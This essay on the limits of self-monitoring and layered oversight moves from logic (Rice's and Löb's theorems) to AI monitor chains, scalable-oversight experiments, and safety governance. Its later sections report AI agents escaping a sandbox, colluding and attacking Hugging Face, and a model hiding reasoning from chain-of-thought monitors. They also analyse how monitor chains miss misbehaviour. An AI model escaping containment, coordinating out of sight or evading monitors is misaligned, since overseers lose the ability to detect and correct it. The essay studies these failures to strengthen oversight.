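A monitor also needs only to distinguish healthy states from failed ones, not to identify every state, and this can take very little information. Engineers often add a single parity bit to a block of memory and set it so that the total number of 1s is even. If any one bit flips, including the parity bit, the total becomes odd, so the check detects the error even though it sorts all possible states into only two groups. It misses errors that flip two bits, and half of all random corruptions. With 32 well-chosen check bits, only about one random corruption in four billion goes undetected.

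The counting argument therefore shows that any self-model smaller than the system will miss some differences. Those differences may not matter, and engineers can often choose which ones the model leaves out.

### A program that defies its predictor

Perhaps a system could oversee itself by predicting what it is about to do. Suppose the robot has a predictor, Q, that takes the text of any program and always correctly outputs which route the program will choose. An engineer can then write a contrary program, D:

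1. D obtains its own text, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. D runs Q on that text.
3. If Q outputs "route 7", D chooses route 8. If Q outputs anything else, D chooses route 7.

Whatever Q outputs about D is wrong, so no predictor can be right about every program. This is a diagonal argument, named after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Cantor built a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal. In 1936 Alan Turing used an argument of this kind to prove that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Determining this is known as the halting problem.

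The argument works only if Q always produces an answer and D runs Q to the end and acts on the result. If D has one second to choose a route and Q takes two, D cannot wait for the prediction. A predictor on a faster computer could then simulate D and predict its choice correctly, as long as D never received the prediction. Q could also output "unknown" for D and still be right whenever it made a prediction.

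Many monitors don't need to make predictions. The gate G checks a route after the planner P has chosen it and before the robot moves, so G will still block the fourth attempt at a blocked aisle even if P is as contrary as D.

The diagonal argument does limit a robot that has to announce its choice in advance and can still react to the announcement. A designer who wants the robot to predict itself reliably has to prevent it from reacting in at least some cases.

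### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof turns a safety checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for every control program, whether it would ever drive the robot off the loading dock. For any program X, we can write a control program that runs X with the motors switched off, then drives the robot off the dock if X finishes. The robot goes off the dock if and only if X finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether X finishes. Since no algorithm can do that for every X, the checker cannot exist.

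The theorem covers all programs, but a warehouse operator needs to check only one. Suppose M's decision depends on a count and a threshold that each take 13 bits. A computer that tests a million combinations a second would get through all 2²⁶, or about 67 million, in just over a minute. In principle the same method works for the whole robot, because a machine with finite memory has finitely many states. But even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to test.

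Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system. He stresses how much computation this takes, comparing it to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions and is therefore solvable only in principle. He adds that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. He thinks a self-modifying system needs this wider certificate because it may turn itself into any of those configurations. But a robot with a fixed amount of memory can't do that, because it stays within the same finite set of states however it rewrites its software.

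Checking after the fact also avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem. Whether P will ever get into a loop depends on everything P might do, but M can count entries in a finite trace to tell whether P has chosen route 7 three times since the last delivery.

A checker can also examine programs in advance if it is allowed to answer "unknown". It might approve only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, since these always finish. It would never approve a program that runs forever, but it would reject many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no checker can be at once sound (approving nothing unsafe), complete (approving everything safe) and tractable (running in a reasonable time). A checker that may answer "unknown" gives up completeness.

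Rice's theorem doesn't favour outside supervision over self-monitoring. A checker on a separate computer faces the same limit, because the theorem is about how hard the question is, wherever the checker runs.

### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

A system that cannot predict its successor might try to rely on the successor's reasoning. The Gödel machine, which accepts a rewrite only with a proof, could install a new version that also acts only on proofs. To approve that version, it would need to prove that whatever the new version proves is true.

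*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) expresses this kind of trust as a theorem. One proof system trusts another about a statement if it can prove "if the other system proves this statement, then the statement is true". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system trusts itself about a statement in this sense, it can also prove the statement. A system can therefore trust itself only about statements it can already prove.

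For the proof, let □φ mean "the system can prove φ", and suppose the system proves □φ → φ, which is self-trust about φ.

1. A version of the trick behind the recursion theorem gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "□ψ → φ".
2. If the system can prove ψ, it can also prove "□ψ → φ". It can prove □ψ as well, because it can recognise its own proofs. Together these give a proof of φ. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
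3. Adding the self-trust □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ.
5. It can therefore prove □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

The proof works whatever φ is. If the system trusted itself about "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examine what this means for a machine that builds its successors. Their agents approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest version of this design runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

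Suppose the robot's improver, R, acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. It is evaluating a replacement, R′, which has the same axioms and the same rule but searches for proofs faster. R can prove that R′ won't take route 7 unless R′ has proved route 7 safe. To conclude that route 7 would then be safe, R must also prove that if a proof of route 7's safety exists from these axioms, route 7 is safe. By Löb's theorem, R can prove this only if it can already prove that route 7 is safe. R would therefore have to find a safety proof for every route R′ might take, but R′ was built because R is too slow to find them all.

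R could approve a successor with weaker axioms if its own axioms were strong enough to prove the weaker ones sound. But that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Despite Löb's theorem, R can still check the proofs that R′ has already found. If R′ submits a proof that route 7 is safe, R can go through it line by line and accept the conclusion. The theorem is an obstacle only when R has to approve all future proofs from R′ without seeing them. R can therefore delegate the search for proofs to R′, but it has to check them itself. The theorem doesn't show that R′ is unsafe or that the axioms are wrong.

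### Partial remedies

Researchers have looked for weaker forms of self-trust that avoid the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of assertibility to a formal system. This lets one agent accept another's judgement that a particular action is permitted. Self-modification is harder, because the first agent has to endorse every such judgement the second might make. The paper's solution is to let the second agent think but not act, which reduces the problem to the easier case. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code, which it then could not improve.

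Another approach gives up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses heuristic estimators, which combine arguments into a best guess and revise it when new arguments arrive. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate of a quantity when given evidence that a good argument for a higher value exists, even before receiving the argument. The paper describes this kind of self-trust as plausible because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply. But such an estimator could give R only a judgment that R′ is probably safe, and that judgment might later change.

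*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects several of the standard logics that economists, philosophers and computer scientists often use to model knowledge and belief. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences like ψ. In a logic of knowledge, for example, whatever an agent knows is true, and by Löb's reasoning the agent can then prove anything. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to give up something that the five steps above rely on, such as the rule that an agent always recognises its own proofs.

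### Gumbau Mezquita's tower of supervisors

Two works from 2026 apply limits like these to supervisors that supervise other supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita imagines a general AI system with a supervisor above it, another above that, and so on. Each can carry out any computation and can modify itself. His Theorem 8 states that no finite tower of supervisors provides an algorithmically certified guarantee that the system at the bottom will stay safe. Nothing supervises the top supervisor, and adding another above it would leave the same problem.

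The theorem builds on an earlier one about a single system that modifies itself. There, Gumbau Mezquita considers whether the next modification will change a program's safety status. This is a property of what the program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine it for every program. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one to input 0.

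The example exposes a gap in the argument. No program is safe after that modification, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can forecast that its next version will be unsafe. No algorithm can determine whether the program is safe now, and this alone makes the question undecidable. Yet he concludes that the forecast is impossible even for programs known to be safe, and Theorem 8 relies on a similar step.

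The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose the new version searches for the first input to which the old version answers 0. Even if the old version answers every input, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the search will end. But his theorem doesn't show that all the systems it covers are this unpredictable.

He also assumes that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises. He argues that a weaker supervisor can examine only part of the system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the rest. But he proves this only for supervisors that test the system on a fixed set of inputs, which a proof checker does not do.

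Suppose a speed limiter outputs the lower of the requested speed and 2 metres per second. A supervisor that tests every whole number from 1 to 100 would miss a faulty version that outputs 500 when the request is 101. A proof that the output never exceeds 2 needs only two cases. If the request is 2 or less, the output equals the request, so it is also 2 or less. If the request is higher, the output is 2. These cases cover every possible request, and a checker can confirm the proof by comparing its few lines with fixed rules.

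The checker never runs the program and always finishes. It can be far less general than the systems it certifies, since the same kind of checker can handle proofs about programs that perform any computation. Unlike the supervisors in Theorem 8, it doesn't need to modify itself.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach under the name "proof-carrying code" and grants that the verifier stays fast. He objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That would make the system less useful but no less safe. He also maintains that certifying each version separately never certifies the whole future. It does if a gate keeps the old version running until the new one passes verification. If the first version is safe, and every accepted change comes with a proof that the result is safe, then all later versions are safe, however many there are.

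This conclusion still depends on the checker, its axioms, the definition of safety and the hardware. As Theorem 8 states, a finite tower has an unsupervised top. But the top can be a small, fixed program that engineers have examined thoroughly, rather than another general AI system whose future behavior nobody can predict.

### Evaluators that cannot tell two things apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. His partition theory describes an evaluator by grouping the inputs it cannot tell apart. The evaluator must give the same verdict to every input in a group.

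In Mahran's example, a judge marks solutions to mathematical problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the 20 solutions into ten pairs. In what he calls an echo test, the judge sends other agents a solution and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from the one it sent.

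- One agent misreads an 8 as a 3. It gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, so it must fail on one of them.
- Another agent reads only the final answer, as the judge does, and passes.
- A third agent reads both the reasoning and the answer. It can pass with exactly the same replies as the second agent.

An agent fails the test if it misses a distinction the judge can make. Passing therefore shows that the agent can make distinctions at least as fine as the judge's, but not whether it can make finer ones.

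The judge cannot detect its own blind spots either. Its report on them would be the same whether it had seen a valid solution or a flawed one with the same answer. Only another evaluator could reveal the difference, and that evaluator may have blind spots too.

Mahran points out that this regress need not be infinite. Each sharper evaluator must split at least one group, so the judge's ten groups leave room for at most ten successively sharper evaluators. The last would distinguish all 20 solutions. But none of the less sharp evaluators could confirm that the last one had no blind spots. It might treat two solutions differently that the others group together, and the others could detect that difference but not check whether its verdicts on those two were right. The regress is therefore finite but ungrounded, because each evaluator's adequacy depends on one that nobody has certified.

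The theory assumes that an agent can either tell two inputs apart completely or not at all, and that the judge tries every input. Mahran acknowledges that real agents distinguish inputs to varying degrees and that testing every input is infeasible. An agent that cannot tell two inputs apart can still pass by replying at random, with a probability of at most one in four. If the judge sends both inputs five times, that probability falls below one in a thousand.

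A greater limitation is that the theory covers differences in computing power but not in perception. A proof can make up for a checker's lack of skill or time, but not for missing information. Suppose P proves that a route is safe if the floor is dry. If G has no sensor for water, it can check every step of the proof and still not know whether the route is safe.

The partition theory is more useful for choosing monitors than for deciding whether monitoring can be complete. Adding a monitor lets a group distinguish more situations only if the new monitor separates two that none of the existing ones can. For the loop that varies by one turn, a second copy of M doesn't help, but a scanner that counts boxes arriving at the packing station does.

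The scanner would help even if P wrote false entries in its trace. Mahran proves that when an evaluator compares a source the system controls with sources the system cannot influence, the system can hide only the differences that all the other sources miss. P could hide which aisle the robot used, but the scanner would expose a false claim that a box had been delivered.

### Coverage and guarantees

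No system can detect every possible failure in itself, because every component able to raise an alarm could fail silently at the same time, leaving nothing inside the system to report it. A system can therefore fully oversee itself only for a limited range of failures, which the designer has to specify.

Within such a range, a finite system can cover everything, including its monitors. Suppose the engineers want to detect the failure of any one component. They build three monitors that test each other in a ring, and each monitor also reads P's trace and the scanner. Each has its own processor, battery and software, and its own switch that can cut power to the motors. If P or one of the monitors fails, and the tests are thorough enough to reveal the failure, at least one healthy monitor can detect it and stop the robot. The robot then has no unmonitored layer for single failures. The earlier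 designs had unmonitored layers partly because their components shared a recorder, a toolkit or a processor, which engineers can duplicate.

A guarantee would also require that failures outside the chosen range never happen. For the ring, this means that two monitors never fail together. For a proof checker, it means that the axioms are consistent and the processor follows its instructions. Tests inside the system can disprove these assumptions but can't prove them. If lightning strikes the charging station and destroys all three monitors, the robot is unprotected, even though the ring covered any failure of a single monitor.

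## What the regress means for overseeing AI systems

Companies that build AI agents use other AI models to monitor them, because the agents write and do far more than people can check. The monitor regress is harder to handle here than in the warehouse robot. Engineers could read all of the robot's monitor, M, because it was only a few lines of code, but nobody can verify a language model by reading its billions of learned numbers. The monitoring model may also be closely related to the model it monitors, with similar training and weaknesses.

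### How little of the work people read

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the chain of monitors OpenAI had in place by August 2026. Classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the case goes to human safety, security and research teams. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

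If each stage reads only what the previous one passes on, no later stage checks the transcripts that the classifiers don't flag. Suppose the agents produce a million transcripts a day, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour, and each stage recognises 90 per cent of the bad transcripts that reach it. The classifiers flag 10,000 transcripts, including 90 of the bad ones. The investigators pass on 81 of those 90, and people recognise about 73. Each stage removes false alarms that would otherwise overwhelm the people at the end, but it also misses some real cases. The chain therefore catches fewer bad transcripts than its first stage does, whereas redundant monitors that check the same transcripts in parallel catch more than any one of them alone.

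The ten bad transcripts that the classifiers missed are among 990,000 others. If people read 100 of these at random, they have about one chance in a thousand of finding a bad one. They would need to read about 66,000 for an even chance. They could instead plant transcripts of known misbehaviour and count how many reach them, much as the test circuit gave M a false trace. But this tests the chain only on the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.

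### When another level of oversight helps

Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews some proposals that repeat this process, so that each model helps train a more capable one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when a chain of overseers is likely to succeed. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop an opponent called Houdini. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles, based on the Elo system from chess:

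chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one that is 400 points behind wins about one in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general measure of each model's ability:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. More capable models played both roles better, but their detection improved faster than their deception.
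- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges. In the main test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. Ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, but only because the stronger attackers' programs were more likely to work. The faults in working programs were no harder to find.
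- In Wargames, a role-playing exercise, an AI tries to escape from a company and a monitor tries to prevent it. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did not.

The next step was to calculate what would happen if people built a chain from such contests. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the model that people want to use. Every step has to succeed. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the formula simplifies to

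chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a) / 400))]ⁿ

Here g is the gap in ability between the first overseer and the final model, n is the number of steps, and a is the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini. For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Steps | Guard's advantage 400 | Guard's advantage 200 | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 15.1% | 5.3% |
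| 2 | 49.5% | 18.4% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 49.9% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 13.5% | 1.2% |

More steps make each contest easier for the overseer because the two sides are closer in ability, but they also add contests the overseer can lose. Three steps are slightly better than two when the overseer has a 400-point advantage, but without an advantage, even two steps are worse than one. The case for adding a level therefore depends on whether the task favours the overseer, as it does when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

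For a final model 400 points above the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates of oversight in the four games are 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. Even the Debate result is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall as the gap grows.

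These figures don't estimate how often real oversight would fail. The models deceived only because their instructions told them to, and the games were simple. The models played only single contests, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for longer chains by multiplying the chances, which treats the steps as independent. If neighbouring models in the chain share a blind spot, one failure makes the next more likely. The calculation also assumes that a model can be trusted as an overseer once it has been overseen successfully, which none of the games tests.

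A chain of this kind has one advantage over a stack with a fixed top layer. Its unmonitored overseer is the first and weakest model, or the people who vouch for it, rather than the most powerful component. A weak model is easier to examine, but examining it reveals little about what will go wrong several steps later.

### Is it easier to judge a critique of a critique?

If checking were easier at higher levels than at lower ones, people could supervise work they couldn't check directly. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares this to how managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments without going through all the details themselves.

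Thirty-two graduates took part in a test of the idea, which used 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question directly. Others wrote a critique, which meant reading two answers with their reasoning and then giving their own. At the next level, participants read two critiques along with the original answers and again gave their own answer.

Accuracy rose at each level. In maths, direct answers were right 66 per cent of the time, critiques 83 per cent and critiques of critiques 91 per cent. But a participant who reads two critiques and two answers is drawing on four other pieces of work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the results with majority votes that took about the same total effort:

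| Subject | One direct answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Maths | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The extra level's advantage over the better of the two votes ranges from zero to 4 percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Participants were faster at the higher level in four of the five subjects, so judging critiques is probably easier. But the evidence that it leads to better answers than a vote is weak, except perhaps in maths.

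In a second experiment, participants judged the work of language models that outperformed them at the task. On hard maths questions, people alone were right 44 per cent of the time and the larger of two models 63 per cent. People who read the model's answers reached 69 per cent, and those who also read its critiques reached 70 per cent. With critiques of those critiques added, accuracy fell to 66 per cent. The same drop appeared in three of the four combinations of model and subject. On one English test, participants became slightly more confident as their accuracy fell. Even so, people did better than the AI output they were judging in ten out of twelve comparisons, which suggests that a less capable overseer can still improve on an AI's work. According to *Confirmation bias*, other studies have found that the benefits of combining people and AI depend heavily on the task.

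The method worked much less well without people. In most cases, critiques by language models were no more accurate than the models' first answers. Wen and colleagues had a model called Qwen2.5 14B compare two answers to difficult questions. When only one was right, the model reached the right answer 55.5 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, it did so only 1.1 per cent of the time, and the next two levels did no better than 1.6 per cent, so a stack of models can pass on a shared mistake without correcting it.

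### Similar models make similar mistakes

A developer might try to avoid this by using a different model as the monitor. Whether that helps depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, they have covered half of the distance between chance and complete agreement:

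(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel and colleagues refine this older measure so that two models no longer count as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers. Their version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this was deserved, since better models also tend to resemble good judges, but a clear effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of a small model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger model's. The small model was from Qwen's own family and the larger one from another company, but the larger one did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 per cent to the small model's 41.

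Buying the monitor from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not avoid it. If the trend continues, monitors will become more likely to make the same mistakes as the models they check, just as people come to depend on them more.

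The same study shows that a real difference between models can help. In 180 training runs, a larger model learned from answers supplied by a smaller one that had specialised in the task. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, surpassing its supervisor's 79.2 per cent. It gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes were least similar at the start.

These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that to establish cause they would need a way to make a model less similar without changing how capable it is. They also measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and two models that miss the same chemistry question may not miss the same attempt at sabotage. All three studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their percentages can't be applied to current monitors. A developer can still use the method by planting known misbehaviour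 and counting how often two candidate monitors miss the same cases before paying for both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

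The published accounts only partly show which layer was unmonitored. OpenAI wrote in August that monitoring had long been an important part of how it develops models, but according to Help Net Security, its monitors had concentrated on high-risk internal deployments and on the main runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. After the incident, OpenAI extended them to all evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. Together, these accounts suggest that the agents were working outside the areas where OpenAI had concentrated its monitors, with the sandbox as the main protection and nothing adequately checking whether it was holding. They don't establish whether no monitor was running or one was running and missed the escape.

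METR's findings also suggest that nobody had checked a second assumption, that the agents were isolated from each other. OpenAI now tests this isolation by having teams of its own models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be cut off from. Monitors that run as agents on shared computers need the same test, because the case for using several monitors depends on keeping them separate.

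OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point of escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The new monitors would therefore have left plenty of time to act. But the people who built them already knew about the incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

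A later case is better evidence. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many incidents the monitors miss, since a missed incident may leave nothing to count.

Speed matters too. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Its teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they cannot. That would have been quick enough in July, but it would be too slow for an agent that could do its damage in ten minutes. The default is sensible, though, because a reviewer who is still unsure is supposed to stop the run.

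### A trace that is becoming harder to read

Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. The model being monitored writes this record itself, and the record is useful only as long as it shows what the model is doing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection in tests that told it to do so. OpenAI says these findings come largely from such tests rather than from ordinary use, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The company's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"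 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial.

Part of the difficulty may come from Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that the model does some of its reasoning in a form that isn't natural language and is much harder for people to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that earlier coverage of the design had caused undue alarm.

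The decrease makes one of OpenAI's more reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors flagged 80 of those cases, while Astra received 40 flags. If the monitors still detect 80 per cent of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If they now detect only 40 per cent, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. The second possibility is extreme. The monitors also examine actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, and OpenAI's other evaluations favour Astra too. But the flags cover only the misbehaviour that the monitors detected, just as the engineers' records of M's failures included only those they had noticed, so fewer flags could mean better behaviour or worse detection.

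OpenAI has proposed several ways to protect the trace. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists two that address problems also found in simpler systems. The first is to store transcripts where nobody, whether an agent or a member of staff, can alter them. The second is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it in training. If the graders saw the reasoning, they might penalise a model for writing that it planned to cheat, and the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the plan and cheating anyway.

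Neither measure can recover information that the model never wrote in the trace. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. The classifiers that read internal activity are one such way, and they would be most valuable if they caught cases that text monitors missed. The published summaries don't report how often they do.

### Safety cases and the people who approve them

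In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, and OpenAI treats them as an aspiration because each increase in AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

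A safety case serves some of the same purpose as the proof that a trusted kernel checks, but people have to judge its argument, whereas a small program can verify the proof. A persuasive safety case can still contain a bad assumption, such as that the sandbox will hold. It helps with the regress because the assumption has to be written down, so readers can ask what evidence supports it and what would detect its failure.

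There also should be no gaps in coverage between one document and the next. The September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where there is a risk of a model getting around oversight. OpenAI says that by November monitoring covered most deployment settings, including every internal one where models use tools, but that still leaves some settings unmonitored. A short public list of what no document or monitor covers would be more useful to outsiders than another description of what is covered.

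Someone then has to read the safety case and approve the next stage. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic, which refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at Google DeepMind, which refers them to internal councils.

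These bodies are more independent than a second copy of a model. But they depend on the same staff for their information, and pressure to release a product could affect everyone from the engineers to the board, which would be a common-cause failure.

### What human reviewers can do

The EU's AI Act also puts people near the top, since Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways this oversight can fail: people may overlook wrong outputs, intervene badly, or introduce errors of their own. The worst arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

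An on-call reviewer at an AI company could easily end up in that position. Suppose an alert arrives with a 2,000-step transcript and a summary by an automated investigator, and the reviewer has 30 minutes to decide what to do. The reviewer will probably rely on the summary and repeat any mistakes the investigator made. Kolt (2025, *Governing AI Agents*) argues more generally that monitoring may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

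Gaube and colleagues propose instead giving different people different views of the system. In their hospital example, an AI tool examines brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, a system designer looks for changes in performance across many scans, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to require retraining. If the tool begins to miss slightly more bleeds in elderly patients, the designer's figures might reveal it, though no single scan will. Patients may still complain if the hospital's figures are wrong.

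All three people watch the tool itself rather than the person below them. None of them has to be better than the others, and any of them can raise an alarm even if the others don't. OpenAI's chain of classifiers, investigators and staff would be stronger if the staff also had their own route to the evidence, such as time to read unflagged transcripts. Random reading would rarely find a rare event, as the earlier arithmetic shows, but it might reveal a common one that the classifiers had never learned to recognise.

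### Outside evaluators, auditors and registers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier review of developers' safety policies, found only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to accept embedded outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. These measures all add overseers from outside the company, which raises the question of who would notice if those overseers did their job badly.

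Embedded evaluators can see the most. They can watch a training run in progress and ask to see the transcripts that nobody flagged. But the company decides what they can see and, if the arrangement is voluntary, can end it. After months of working beside the company's staff, evaluators may also come to share their assumptions. The best check on evaluators is letting them publish their findings without the company's permission, including a list of what they asked for and didn't get, so that other experts can judge their work. Otherwise, the public has to trust them much as it previously trusted the company.

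An annual auditor sees less and arrives later. In July, a little over 30 hours passed between the point when an alert would have been possible and the break-in, and a yearly inspection can't act that quickly. An auditor can, however, test the parts that are supposed to act quickly by planting bad transcripts, timing the response and comparing the company's records with copies stored elsewhere. Engineers do the same jobs for a trusted kernel before it runs. But training runs and monitors can change many times between audits, so a good result in January may no longer apply by June.

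If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a lenient auditor will find more customers than a strict one. A register of who does the audits can make this easier to discover, and it gives the public somewhere to look when an audit goes wrong. But a register alone cannot show that an audit was sound. Whoever runs it also needs the money and expertise to repeat a sample of audits independently.

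Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise needed to oversee agents. They find that the EU's AI Act leaves much to industry through voluntary codes and technical standards, and that intermittent monitoring doesn't equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems have also been delayed, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

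So the regress continues outside the company, from the auditor to the register, then to the agency that runs it, and finally to legislators, courts and voters. It becomes less damaging at each step because these overseers have different interests and information, and can examine each other's work in public. But oversight also becomes slower. Voters can remove a government that neglected AI safety, but not quickly enough to stop a training run already under way.

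### A small last layer or many different overseers

A developer could conclude that the designers of any oversight system should identify its unmonitored layer and keep that layer small, outside the system and open to inspection. A developer could also conclude that money is better spent on many different, overlapping overseers.

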